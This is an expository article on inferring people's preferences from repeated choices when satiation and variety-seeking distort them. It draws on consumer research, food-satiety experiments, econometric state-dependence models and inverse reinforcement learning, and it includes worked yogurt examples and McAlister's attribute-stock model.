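# Learning What People Like When Satiation and Variety-Seeking Shape Their Choices

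## What do satiation and variety-seeking do to the choices people make?

Preference learning means working out what people like from what they choose. Economists have long done it with purchase records, and recommender systems now do it with clicks, plays and orders. It is harder with things people consume repeatedly, such as food, music and television, because consuming something changes how much a person wants it afterwards. *Satiation* is a temporary fall in enjoyment of an item caused by recently consuming it or something like it. *Base preference* is how much a person likes an item when not satiated on it. *Variety-seeking* is switching between items for any reason other than a change in price, availability or base preference. Satiation is one of several causes of variety-seeking.

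Take a person who loves strawberry yogurt and today picks vanilla. The choice could mean any of these things:

- The shop had run out of strawberry, or had cut the price of vanilla.
- The vanilla was for somebody else in the house, or for a recipe.
- The person has gone off strawberry for good.
- The person ate strawberry on each of the last four days and is tired of it for now.
- The person ate peach and raspberry this week and is tired of fruit flavours in general.
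- The person has never tried this vanilla and wants to know what it is like.
- The person simply felt like a change.
- A friend had just taken strawberry, and the person did not want to look like a copycat.

Each reading supports a different prediction about tomorrow. If the shop had run out of strawberry, it is still the person's most likely choice. If the person is tired of it, they are unlikely to choose it tomorrow but likely to choose it next week. The estimate of how much they like strawberry should be lowered only if they have permanently lost their taste for it.

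Real histories mix these causes. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, gives an extract from a soft-drink diary: Coke on Monday and Tuesday, Dr. Pepper on Wednesday, 7-Up on Thursday, Pepsi on Friday and club soda on Saturday. The drinker could explain every switch. Dr. Pepper was cheap that day, 7-Up was a change of pace, the Pepsi replaced a Coke that was unavailable, and the club soda went into a glass of Scotch. Only the 7-Up was chosen for variety, and nobody could have told that from the list of drinks alone.

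### From choices to values

A system that learns preferences starts from a record of occasions: the items the person could have had each time, and the one the person took. It gives every item a number, its value, and searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. For that it needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is the logit rule. For strawberry and vanilla, with values $u_S$ and $u_V$, it reads

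$$P(\text{strawberry}) = \frac{e^{u_S}}{e^{u_S}+e^{u_V}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_S-u_V)}}$$

Each additional item on the shelf adds one term to the denominator. The two-item version is also called the Bradley–Terry model.

Only the gap between the values matters, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. Strawberry has a 50% chance when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. The same rule lets us estimate the gap from a person's choices. If the person took strawberry $k$ times out of $n$, the probability of that record is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, where $p$ is the chance of strawberry on any one occasion. This expression is largest at $p = k/n$, so the estimated gap is $\ln\big(k/(n-k)\big)$. For sixteen strawberries in twenty choices, the estimate is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

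The rule is designed to allow inconsistent choices. One standard derivation assumes that a new random amount is added to each option's value on every occasion, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. The random amounts must follow a Gumbel distribution for the formula to be exact. Under this rule, the four vanilla choices in twenty are noise and are consistent with a love of strawberry.

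The formula implicitly assumes that $u_S$ does not change over time. Strawberry has the same value on Friday whether the person ate it on Thursday or has not eaten it for a month, and the noise on Friday is independent of the noise on Thursday. The order of the choices therefore has no effect on the estimate. Sixteen strawberries in a row followed by four vanillas yield the same estimate as a vanilla every fifth day, although most people would interpret those two histories very differently. A system that gives each item one fixed value, whatever the person consumed before, is called a *static learner*.

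Marketing researchers call a chooser with fixed probabilities "zero-order", and some define variety-seeking as a departure from this pattern. Under the definition Kahn and Raju used in 1991, a person seeks variety if, having just bought a brand, they are less likely to buy it again next time than a zero-order chooser would be. This definition is useful because anyone can check it against a purchase history, but it does not explain why the chance of buying the brand again fell.

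Bass, Pessemier and Lehmann ran a soft-drink study in 1972 that controlled for marketing and for the situation. McAlister reports that their subjects still picked the brand they had named as their favourite only about half the time. Bass and his co-authors attributed the other half to a random component in choice that arises from variety-seeking, and Bass later built a general theory of brand switching on it. McAlister objected that treating variety-seeking as random makes it impossible to understand by definition. If people respond to what they have just had, some of the "noise" in the logit rule follows a pattern in the order of their choices, which a static learner discards.

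### Why people switch

By the early 1980s, some researchers treated switching as inexplicable, while others tried to explain it. In *Variety Seeking Behavior*, McAlister and Pessemier (1982) tried to unite the two approaches by classifying the causes of switching. They mainly distinguish derived from direct variation. Variation is derived when a person switches to get something else they want, as when they buy Dr. Pepper because it is cheap or soda to mix with Scotch. It is direct when the person values the change itself.

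van Trijp (1995), in *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, built on this division and complained that most empirical work ignored it. Models fitted to purchase histories can separate people who repeat from people who vary, but many of them cannot tell direct from derived variation, so a "variety-seeking parameter" may be picking up price cuts and empty shelves. Van Trijp kept the term variety-seeking for direct variation only. The definition at the head of this section is a little wider, since it also lets in people who switch to make an impression on others.

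Van Trijp's own account gives each item two sources of value. One is static, and corresponds to base preference. The other is dynamic and depends on what the person had last time. A person switches from strawberry to vanilla when the total for vanilla is higher, which can happen while strawberry keeps the higher static value. Three processes feed the dynamic part:

- *Boredom* attaches to one item. Strawberry yogurt loses some appeal, and every other flavour gains in comparison.
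- *Attribute satiation* attaches to a property. A person who has had enough of sweet fruit flavours will find peach less appealing too, even without having eaten any peach.
- *Curiosity* leaves strawberry alone and raises the appeal of something the person has not had lately, or has never had.

Van Trijp explained all three with the psychological idea that people have a level of stimulation they find most pleasant and vary their choices to get closer to it. That level differs from person to person, and van Trijp developed a questionnaire, VARSEEK, to measure how much people seek variety in food. He tested his explanation with a large consumer panel that recorded what people bought and why they switched brands. People with high VARSEEK scores did more true variety-seeking. It was also more common where buyers cared little about the category, had weak brand loyalty, and bought the product for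 pleasure. Self-reported motives are not perfectly reliable, but they can show whether someone switched for a change of pace or because of a price cut, which a purchase history alone often cannot.

Curiosity is a form of *novelty-seeking*, which means choosing an item because it is new to the person, for stimulation or for information. It shows up in early experiments on brand loyalty, where people chose repeatedly among unfamiliar products. According to McAlister, they first worked through the options systematically, then settled on a few favourites and alternated among those. In the first phase people are still finding out what they like, so choosing a product is weak evidence that they like it. The later alternation needs some other explanation, because by then they have little left to find out.

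Other people also influence what we choose. Ariely and Levav (2000), in *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings*, tracked what customers ordered when everyone at the table ordered aloud in turn. Tables at lunch ordered a wider variety of dishes than random draws from all the individual orders would have produced. With beer, the extra variety disappeared when group members chose strictly as individuals, so it came from members reacting to one another rather than from an unusual mix of tastes. With wine, the researchers traced people's motives to gathering information and appearing unique. Some of these choices left people less satisfied and more regretful. Such choices make it harder to learn what people like, because someone who orders the third-best beer after two friends have taken the better ones is responding more to the friends' orders than to their own taste in beer.

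### How fast satiation comes, and how fast it goes

Satiation can reverse a choice within one sitting. In *Savoring Satiety*, a 2025 brain-imaging experiment, participants repeatedly rated a glucose drink and plain water. Their liking for the glucose fell, their liking for the water rose, and in the second half of the task they chose water on every trial. A static learner trained only on those later trials would infer that these people generally prefer water to the glucose drink.

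The classic demonstration is *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981). Thirty-two students tasted eight foods, from roast beef to raisins, and rated each on a scale from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each then ate as much as they wanted of one food for lunch and rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, ratings had fallen by an average of 0.97 points for the food they had eaten and 0.27 points for the foods they had only tasted. After twenty minutes, the drops were 0.83 and 0.26. The pattern held for every food except roast beef, which kept its appeal.

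In a follow-up, experimenters gave 24 people a lunch of sausages or cheese on crackers, then an unexpected second course. People who got the other food for their second course ate 2,937 kilojoules of it on average, compared with 1,394 for people who got the same food again. The more a person's liking rating for a food had fallen, the less of it they went on to eat. Fullness alone doesn't explain the difference, since it would have reduced how much both groups ate equally.

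Researchers call this *sensory-specific satiety* because people tire of the sensory properties of what they have eaten, while their liking for other foods stays largely the same. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, a review of research on satiation, reports that the drop in liking spreads to other foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell, while a shared nutrient matters much less. Rolls and colleagues found a hint of this spread when eating sausages lowered people's liking for chicken. Flavour is usually the property that matters most, although for bread it seems to be hardness. Redden also cites Inman (2001), who found that buyers of chips switched flavours more than they switched brands. So "item" may be the wrong unit for a learner to track. Someone who has just finished a bag of one brand's salt-and-vinegar chips is probably tired of that flavour in other brands too.

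Memory and attention also affect satiation. Redden describes studies in which distraction during a meal weakened later satiation, and others in which people with amnesia satiated less because they could not remember having eaten. People who ate jelly beans under specific labels such as "cherry" tired of them more slowly than people who ate the same beans labeled "jelly bean". Changing people's sense of elapsed time with a fast-running clock also had an effect, and those who thought less time had passed since they last had something were more satiated on it. Two people with identical consumption records can therefore differ in how satiated they are.

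*Recovery* is the return of enjoyment towards its earlier level as time passes without consumption. How long it takes depends heavily on whether one measures people's ratings of a food or how much of it they eat. In *The time course of sensory-specific satiety* (Hetherington, Rolls and Burley, 1989), women ate one food and then rated nine foods at intervals for an hour. Liking was lowest two minutes after the meal. Over the hour, only the best-liked food, cheese on crackers, partly recovered its taste and texture ratings. Yet when the women were given a second course at the end of the hour, they ate about as much of it whether or not it was the food they had already eaten, so the amount they ate no longer showed satiation, although their ratings still did.

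Results conflict on whether people fully recover from satiation when the time between servings is longer, such as a week. In one laboratory experiment, 32 women ate macaroni and cheese five times, either daily for a week or weekly for five weeks. The daily eaters tired of it and ate less, but the weekly eaters did not, which suggests that a week is enough for full recovery. In a home trial, however, 105 people had a meat sauce with dinner once a week for ten weeks, and their boredom rose substantially while their ratings fell. Some always got the same flavour, some got one of three flavours in random order, and some chose among the three themselves. The effect was strongest in the single-flavour group and weakest in the free-choice group, and the single-flavour group also ate less than the free-choice group.

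The two experiments differ in the food, the setting, the number of servings and the measures, so it is hard to say which difference explains their results. The number of servings is a plausible cause. If a little satiation carries over from each week to the next, it might be noticeable after ten servings but not after five. In any case, a week between servings does not always prevent satiation. Three flavours served in random order also helped less than letting people choose among the same three. People who choose for themselves can avoid a flavour they are tired of, which may explain the difference.

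Satiation can also build up over months. Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*, tested 48 Ethiopian men in a refugee settlement in Sudan. Half had lived on the same rations for about six months and half for two days. The long-stay men rated three ration foods at 0.28 on the same scale from +2 to −2, and three comparable foods from the local market at 1.31. The newcomers rated the two sets at 1.31 and 1.29. The men were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but the long-stay group liked the market foods as much as the newcomers did, so general misery in the camp is an unlikely explanation for the low ratings of the rations. Ordinary satiation from the last meal does not explain the result either, because both groups had eaten the rations that morning. People in the settlement often traded rations for smaller amounts of less nutritious food to vary their diet.

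People tire of some things more than others. Rolls and de Waal cite army-style menu studies from the 1950s in which tinned meats and vegetables lost appeal over several weeks while bread and milk did not. Hetherington, Bell and Rolls (2000), in *Effects of repeat consumption on pleasantness, preference and intake*, found that repeated eating reduced people's liking for chocolate but not for french fries. Recovery may take longer for some things other than food. Redden describes an experiment in which people heard the chorus of a favourite song twenty times, and their enjoyment of it had hardly recovered three weeks later. A designer therefore has no single recovery time to build in.

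### When repetition raises liking

Repeated exposure alone can also make people like something more. Psychologists call this the *mere exposure* effect, which goes back to work by Robert Zajonc in 1968. Redden treats it as an exception to satiation that occurs mostly with things that are new to a person. In a 1992 study by Kahneman and Snell, people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less by the end but came to like it more.

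Repeated exposure to a food can have quite a small effect on how much people like it. *Can the Palatability of Healthy, Satiety-Promoting Foods Increase with Repeated Exposure* describes 42 people on a weight-loss programme who rated 28 foods at the start, after three weeks and after six. The programme supplied about half of the foods. Ratings of the supplied foods rose by around 4%, whether or not they contained beans or other pulses, which the researchers had chosen as a healthy food that people might need time to get used to.

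Satiation and mere exposure are compatible, and people probably experience both with a new food. Early servings teach them to like it, and later ones reduce that liking if they come too close together. Liking returns to its earlier level after a person recovers from satiation, but someone who has learned to like plain yogurt has a new base preference, and a system would be wrong to expect the old one to return.

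### The appetite for variety also varies

There is reason to think that people's taste for variety changes, as well as their liking for particular items. In *Does Time of Day Affect Variety-Seeking?*, Gullo, Berger and colleagues (2019) review studies showing that people choose more variety when others are watching, when they are in a good mood, and when they feel confined by a narrow space. Bodily arousal, which Gullo and colleagues measured by temperature, is low in the morning, climbs steeply until about midday and then levels off. They predicted that variety-seeking would follow the same daily curve, reasoning that people who feel more stimulated want more stimulation.

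They first analyzed checkout records from a Californian supermarket, covering 1,115,133 households over 25 months. For each shopping trip, they divided the number of different products a household bought in a category by the total number of items it bought in that category, so four yogurts of two kinds score 0.5. They then compared each household's scores only with its own scores at other hours, for the same category and basket size. Variety rose through the morning and then leveled off, much as arousal does. It also started higher on days when the sun rose earlier.

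The effect is tiny, but easy to detect with that many households. From 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. the fitted curve rises by about 0.01 on a measure that runs up to 1. In the researchers' example, an evening shopper buying five yogurts is 6.5% more likely than a morning shopper to choose four kinds instead of three. The effect could also arise because people shop for themselves in the morning and for the family later on, which can't be ruled out from till records.

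The laboratory effect was much larger. The researchers randomly assigned students to come in at 7:30 a.m., 12:30 p.m. or 5:30 p.m. and asked them to imagine buying six highlighter pens in any mix of six colours. The morning group picked 3.62 colours on average, the midday group 4.36 and the evening group 5.04. Body temperature statistically accounted for part of the difference. The analysis included only 70 students, though, and the gap between morning and midday could easily be chance. A larger online study of 749 people choosing activities for the coming week found an effect in the same direction, but time of day explained only about 1% of the variation between people.

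Roehm and Roehm (2004) had earlier claimed the reverse in *Variety-Seeking and Time of Day*. They argued from two experiments in the United States that people seek more variety when arousal is low, to make up for the lack of stimulation. Trinh (2025), in *Variety-seeking and time of day*, tried to replicate that result and could not. Variety-seeking rose from morning to afternoon, as Gullo and colleagues had found. A summary on a marketing site, New Neuromarketing's *Afternoon Cravings*, describes Trinh's data as three years of individual purchases in the UK of food and drink to be consumed outside the home. If that is right, it also answers the worry about family shopping, since people who are out mostly buy lunch for themselves.

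The pattern does not hold everywhere. Liang, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Wake up and search for coffee*, found that variety-seeking on an online marketplace peaked in the early morning and then declined. Harmali (2025), in a doctoral thesis at Monash University, found that people sought less variety in music and podcasts in the morning and more in the evening, but attributed this to self-control declining over the day rather than to arousal. The food results now agree fairly well, but the direction for other goods is unsettled, and so is the mechanism. It does seem safe to conclude that the same person, with the same base preferences and the same recent meals, will want somewhat more variety at some hours than at others.

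### Choosing now and choosing ahead

The experiments described so far also mix two kinds of decision. In *choice at the time*, a person chooses one item just before consuming it, as the drinkers did when they switched from glucose to water. In *advance choice*, a person chooses several items at once for later occasions, such as a week's yogurts or activities. Researchers call these sequential and simultaneous choice. Much of the work on variety compares them, including the long dispute over the "diversification bias".

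Satiation affects choices made just before eating differently from choices made in advance. Someone picking a yogurt from the fridge on Thursday can tell whether strawberry still appeals. When the same person buys five pots on Saturday for the week ahead, they have to predict how tired of strawberry they will be after eating it for three days, and how much of that will wear off overnight.

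## What does a learner get wrong if it ignores satiation?

Suppose a person eats one yogurt every morning and chooses between strawberry (A) and vanilla (B). When they are not satiated on either, A is worth 10 points of enjoyment and B is worth 8. A flavour they ate the day before loses 3 points, but it returns to full value after one day without it. Each morning the person picks the flavour they will enjoy more.

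On the first morning, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, so the person chooses A. On the second, A is worth only 7, so they choose B. On the third, A is back at 10 and B has dropped to 5, so they choose A again. The choices keep alternating. A static learner counts equal numbers of each flavour, estimates the gap in value as $\ln 1 = 0$, and treats the person as indifferent.

While the person has yogurt every day, this mistake does little harm, because a system can simply copy the alternation. It does more harm if the person starts having yogurt only on Sundays. If a week is enough for full recovery, A is now worth 10 every time, but the system would still alternate.

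| Four servings | One day apart | One week apart |
|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 10 + 8 + 10 + 8 = 36 | 36 |
| AAAA | 10 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 31 | 40 |
| BBBB | 8 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 23 | 32 |

A learner that assumes the person is indifferent has no basis for choosing among the three Sunday plans. The person loses 4 of a possible 40 points if the learner copies the old pattern, and 8 if it settles on B.

This difference between copying people and understanding them is familiar in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's goals, or "reward", from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng that a system can imitate an expert by matching certain averages of the expert's behaviour, even though those averages do not determine a unique reward.

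Real people are less regular than the yogurt eater, so this version adds the noise of the logit rule. On a morning after B, A leads by 10 − 5 = 5 points and the person takes it 99% of the time. On a morning after A, A trails by 1 point and they take it 27% of the time. Over a long record, A makes up 58% of the choices. A static learner therefore estimates a gap of 0.31 when the true gap is 2. It would predict that the person chooses A on 58% of Sundays, but they would choose it on 88%.

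### Other explanations for the same record

Some of the reasons for a single switch can also produce roughly equal numbers of A and B over a whole record. The shop might have A only half the time, or two people might share an account, one eating only A and the other only B. A novelty-seeker might be trying each flavour a few times before settling. Or the person might like both about equally and leave each morning to chance. The totals cannot separate these cases from satiation, but other data can:

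| Cause | Order of daily choices | Choices a week apart | Ratings while eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Mostly alternating | Mostly A | A higher |
| Near-equal tastes | Switches about half the time | About 50:50 | About equal |
| Shared account | Depends on who eats when | About 50:50 | Two opposite sets of ratings |
| Novelty-seeking | Switching fades with familiarity | Depends on what they have tried | May be low for either |
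| Restricted availability | Follows the stock | Follows the stock | A higher |

The order of choices is the easiest of these to use, since most logs already include dates. The noisy yogurt eater switches flavours on 84% of mornings, compared with 50% for someone who chooses by tossing a coin. A fair coin would produce twenty strictly alternating choices about once in 524,000 attempts. But choices also alternate perfectly when two housemates take turns or a shop rotates its stock. A learner can tell satiation from turn-taking by looking at choices after a week's gap, and from stock rotation by checking a log of what was on the shelf.

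Even a static learner would rank the flavours correctly from enjoyment ratings here. Someone who alternates eats each flavour only after recovering from it, so their ratings would average 10 for A and 8 for B. This works only because the person controls the timing, and it can fail when a recommender controls it instead.

Purchase records are the least informative. A monthly receipt for fifteen pots of each flavour is compatible with every row of the table. It doesn't show who ate the pots, when or in what order they ate them, or whether some were thrown away. A record made each time somebody opens a pot supplies most of this information.

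### Why the intervals have to vary

A learner with a satiation term and a long daily record can solve the problem if both flavours lose the same amount. If $g$ is the base gap between A and B and $d$ is the loss, the log-odds of choosing A are $g-d$ on a morning after A and $g+d$ on a morning after B. In the example, the learner would find −1 and 5. Half their sum is the base gap, 2, and half their difference is the loss, 3.

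The earlier section described people who tired of chocolate but not of french fries, so equal losses are a risky assumption. If A loses $d_A$ and B loses $d_B$, the same daily record gives

$$g - d_A = -1, \qquad g + d_B = 5$$

The learner now has two equations for three unknowns, so the true values, a gap of 2 and losses of 3 for both A and B, are not the only ones that fit perfectly. A gap of 4 with losses of 5 for A and 1 for B also does, as does a gap of 0 with losses of 1 for A and 5 for B. People with these three sets of values and the same noise would behave identically when choosing every day. On Sundays, after full recovery, they would choose A 88%, 98% and 50% of the time, respectively.

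No amount of daily data can fully separate a person's taste from the effects of past choices. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, note the same problem in a general model of repeated choice. Every choice follows an earlier one, so adding a constant to all the past-choice effects on an item has the same consequences as changing the person's taste for it. The learner needs occasions when the person has recently eaten neither flavour, such as after a holiday or a week of porridge. The log-odds of the first choice after such a break are $g$, so a few of these choices help the learner more than another year of daily data.

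### Past choices and differences between people

Few people generate a long enough record, so a learner usually pools records from many people. Pooling creates a second problem, which economists encountered while studying employment. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Working may change them or their prospects, or some people may always have been more likely to work. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, called the first explanation *true state dependence* and the second *spurious state dependence*.

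Heckman illustrated the difference with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn, puts it back, and experiences some event if the ball is red. In one version, people have different mixtures of red and black balls that never change. A person's past draws help predict the next one only because they are evidence of the mixture. In another version, everyone starts with the same urn, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls, so past draws affect future ones. With satiation, drawing a red ball would instead temporarily remove some red balls. In a further version, the contents drift at random whatever the person draws, the way a craving for strawberries might come and go regardless of what one eats.

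A learner that pools people without accounting for differences in their underlying tendencies will overestimate how much past choices encourage repetition. Heckman found that past employment affected later employment among married women beyond their childbearing years, but that estimates with poor controls for personal differences greatly overstated the effect.

With satiation, the bias can hide the effect completely. In one example, half the customers prefer A. They always choose A the day after B, and they choose it again two times in three the day after A. The other half prefer B and follow the same pattern with the flavours swapped. Every customer is therefore less likely to choose a flavour if they had it yesterday. Among all the customers who had A yesterday, three quarters prefer A, and two thirds of those have it again today. The other quarter prefer B and never have A two days in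 a row, so half of the group has A today. Half of the customers who had B yesterday also have A today, so an analyst of the pooled data would find no effect of past choices.

Satiation and *inertia*, the tendency to choose the same thing again, can also cancel out in a population average. If each choice makes half of the population more likely to repeat it and the other half less likely by the same amount, the average effect is zero even though everyone is affected. One person can also show both tendencies, by staying with a brand while rotating its flavours.

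Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that inertia in brand choice remained after flexible controls for differences between people, and that tastes drifting over time did not explain it. They considered loyalty, formed by buying or using a product, as one possible reason. This is good evidence that past choices affect later ones in shopping data, but it shows only the net effect of inertia and any satiation that offsets it. People have time to recover between weekly shopping trips, so satiation from day to day could be strong in the same households and barely affect what they buy.

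Order helps again, and it does so without anyone having to estimate each person's taste. Compare two four-day records, AABB and ABAB. Both start with A, end with B and contain two of each. If each person simply has fixed tastes, the two records are equally likely. Writing $P(A|B)$ for the chance of A on a day after B, and giving both flavours a loss of 3, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{P(AABB)}{P(ABAB)} = \frac{P(A|A)\,P(B|B)}{P(B|A)\,P(A|B)} = e^{g-3}\,e^{-(g+3)} = e^{-6}$$

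or about 1 in 400. The base gap $g$ has dropped out, so the ratio is the same for strawberry lovers and vanilla lovers, and pooling them is harmless. In the population where the averages cancelled, AABB never occurs, while ABAB is common.

Dano and colleagues extend this reasoning to many items and to changing prices. A person's fixed tastes contribute the same total whatever the order of their choices, so comparing suitably shuffled sequences cancels that contribution. The method needs at least three choices after the first. Even then, choices may depend on order for reasons other than satiation. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) warns that a failed shuffling test does not distinguish an effect of past choices from persistent moods or changing tastes.

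The errors can be large. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) sorted households that buy cola into as many as ten types and found that ignoring the differences between types understated the response of demand to price by up to 85%. The analyst also doesn't know what a person had just before the record starts. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) used simulations and shopping panels and found that common shortcuts for this gap could distort the estimated effect of past choices by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long panels.

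### When the recommender fills in the record

So far we have assumed that the person can choose from every item, but users of a recommender system choose from what it shows them, and the system then learns from those choices. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that a missing click may reflect *exposure bias*, meaning that the user never saw the item, so the missing click is not evidence about their interest. Items near the top of a list also attract more attention regardless of their merits. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how an item can look weak because the system tends to show it beside popular alternatives.

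These errors can reinforce themselves. In a two-item example from *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), once the algorithm estimates that a user prefers item 1, it recommends item 1 more often, and item 1 comes to fill the user's history. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found in simulations that recommenders trained on choices they had influenced made users' behaviour more alike without a matching gain in utility for users.

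The direction in which satiation biases a learner's estimates depends on what the system measures. If it measures ratings, serving a favourite more often lowers the favourite's average. Suppose a recommender serves the yogurt eater A from Monday to Saturday and B on Sunday, every week. Monday's A follows a B and scores 10, but the other five score 7, so A averages 7.5. B always follows a run of A, so it scores its full 8. A static learner trained on these ratings ranks B above A, although the person prefers A by 2 points when satiated with neither.

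A learner that counts consumption would make the opposite mistake, crediting A with six servings and B with one. Many recommenders rely on counts. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) notes that some treat how many times a user plays a song as the main sign of how much the user likes the artist, and criticises this for overlooking the satiation that builds up with repetition.

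Once a system retrains on its own results, its designers may no longer be able to tell what it has learned. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that better predictions can mean that the system models its users better, that the users have changed, or that the system has trained them to behave as it predicts. Similarly, a drop in A's ratings could reflect a lasting change of taste or temporary satiation after six strawberry yogurts in a row. To find out which, the system could stop serving A for a week and then offer both options. It would also need to log what it offered each time and what the user took.

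### Inference with the wrong model of the person

Any method that infers preferences needs a model of how preferences produce behaviour, and every such model is partly wrong. A static learner, which ignores satiation, is one example. The general question is how much a wrong model distorts the inferred preferences.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging result. The discouraging one applies to choices along a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, they could construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the learner would get that person's reward badly wrong. But the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider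 unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never push a person who already prefers it towards vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average mismatch between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, so a better model of the person gives a tighter limit on the error.

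Hong and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, with navigators who underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about later rewards. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players try to land a spacecraft on a pad, and built a model that imitated them. As they shifted the learner's assumptions about the players from a near-perfect pilot towards this model, its estimate of the players' goal steadily improved. This was a small test, with ten people playing one game, and it didn't involve satiation.

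The same pattern appears in the yogurt example, where the true loss for the flavour eaten yesterday is 3 and the true base gap is 2. Suppose a learner has a long, noisy record, assumes a value for the loss, and then fits the gap. With no assumed loss, it estimates a gap of 0.31, as before. With a loss of 1 it estimates 0.56, with a loss of 2 it estimates 1.13, and with the correct loss it recovers 2. With a loss of 4, it overshoots to 2.98. A rough allowance for satiation is better than none, but too large an allowance exaggerates how much people like their favourites.

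Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that the three most common models of behaviour are not robust to even slight errors in the assumed rules for how one situation leads to the next. Recovery is such a rule, because it determines how satiated a person will be tomorrow given what they eat today. Hong and colleagues derived a bound that covers errors of this kind. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and consider the worst case. A learner that estimates two base values and a satiation loss is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting. One that fits an unrestricted function of a person's whole history is closer to Skalse and Abate's, so a wrong recovery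 time is more likely to mislead it.

Changing from daily to weekly yogurts tests what researchers call *transfer*, the use of a learned reward under new conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when people are slightly mistaken about their goal, or noisier than the learner assumes, the learned reward transfers about as well as their own behaviour does, provided that a single reward close to the true one explains what they do in every setting. A static learner doesn't meet that condition, because the best fixed gap is 0.31 for daily yogurts and 2 for weekly ones, so no single value explains both. If the learner's description of the situation includes what the person ate yesterday, the same base values work in both settings.

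Novelty-seeking needs a different model, because the person is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies this case, using the example of someone who explores film genres before realising that they like thrillers most. If the person's choices improve over time, a system can identify their best option by assuming it is whatever they chose last. But the system may be unable to infer how strongly they prefer that option unless it makes further assumptions about how they learn.

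For a satiated person who chooses ABAB, this rule predicts the wrong flavour every morning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also give a version that remembers the last choice separately for each situation. That version works if the situation includes yesterday's yogurt, because the last time the person had eaten A the day before, they chose B. It would still make no prediction on the first Sunday, because the person has never been in that situation before.

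All of these methods assume something about how people turn preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They split a person into a reward and a "planner", the process that converts the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. ABAB could come from someone who prefers A and tires of it, someone who has no preferences and alternates mechanically, or someone who hates yogurt and reliably picks the worse one. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest.

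This result still holds when the intervals vary, because a perverse enough planner can account for the Sunday choices too. To rule out such a planner, the learner needs an assumption that does not come from the behaviour itself. For yogurt, it is enough to make the mild assumption that a rested person choosing something to eat immediately usually takes what they will enjoy more.

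## How can a model separate lasting preference from passing satiation?

A model that allows for satiation tracks what a person has consumed and gives each item less weight as time passes. When past consumption carries no weight, the model's predictions depend only on the person's base preference. Researchers disagree about what to track, how its effect should fade, and whether to learn from people's choices or ratings.

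### Stocks of attributes

McAlister's model, published in its final form in 1982, keeps one account per attribute. A soft drink contains some amount of sweetness, caffeine and so on. Drinking it adds those amounts to the person's stocks, and a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of each stock survives to the next day. If $I_{j,t}$ is the stock of attribute $j$ just before the choice on day $t$, and $X_{j,t-1}$ is the amount in the previous day's drink, then

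$$I_{j,t} = \gamma\,(I_{j,t-1} + X_{j,t-1})$$

In McAlister's illustration, a Coke contains 9 units of caffeine, a Dr. Pepper contains 7, and half the stock remains after each day. A Coke on Monday leaves a stock of 4.5 on Tuesday. A second Coke that day raises it to 13.5, which falls to 6.75 by Wednesday, when a Dr. Pepper raises it to 13.75.

The person also has an ideal stock of each attribute, $X^*_j$, and likes a drink less the further it would leave them from that ideal:

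$$V_{k,t} = -\sum_j w_j\,\big(I_{j,t} + X_{kj} - X^*_j\big)^2$$

Here $V_{k,t}$ is the appeal of drink $k$ on day $t$, $X_{kj}$ is the amount of attribute $j$ in it, and $w_j$ is how much that attribute matters to the person. The ideals and weights are the lasting part of the person's taste, and the stocks are the passing part.

When a model tracks consumption by attribute, one drink can satiate a person on another. McAlister contrasts this with a 1978 model by Abel Jeuland, which tracked consumption of each brand separately. Suppose one person has just had Pepsi, Dr. Pepper, RC Cola and another Pepsi, while a second has had three 7-Ups, a Mountain Dew and a Sprite. Neither has drunk a Coke, so Jeuland's model gives them the same appetite for one. In McAlister's model, the first person has a large stock of caffeine and the second a small one, so Coke will probably appeal to them differently.

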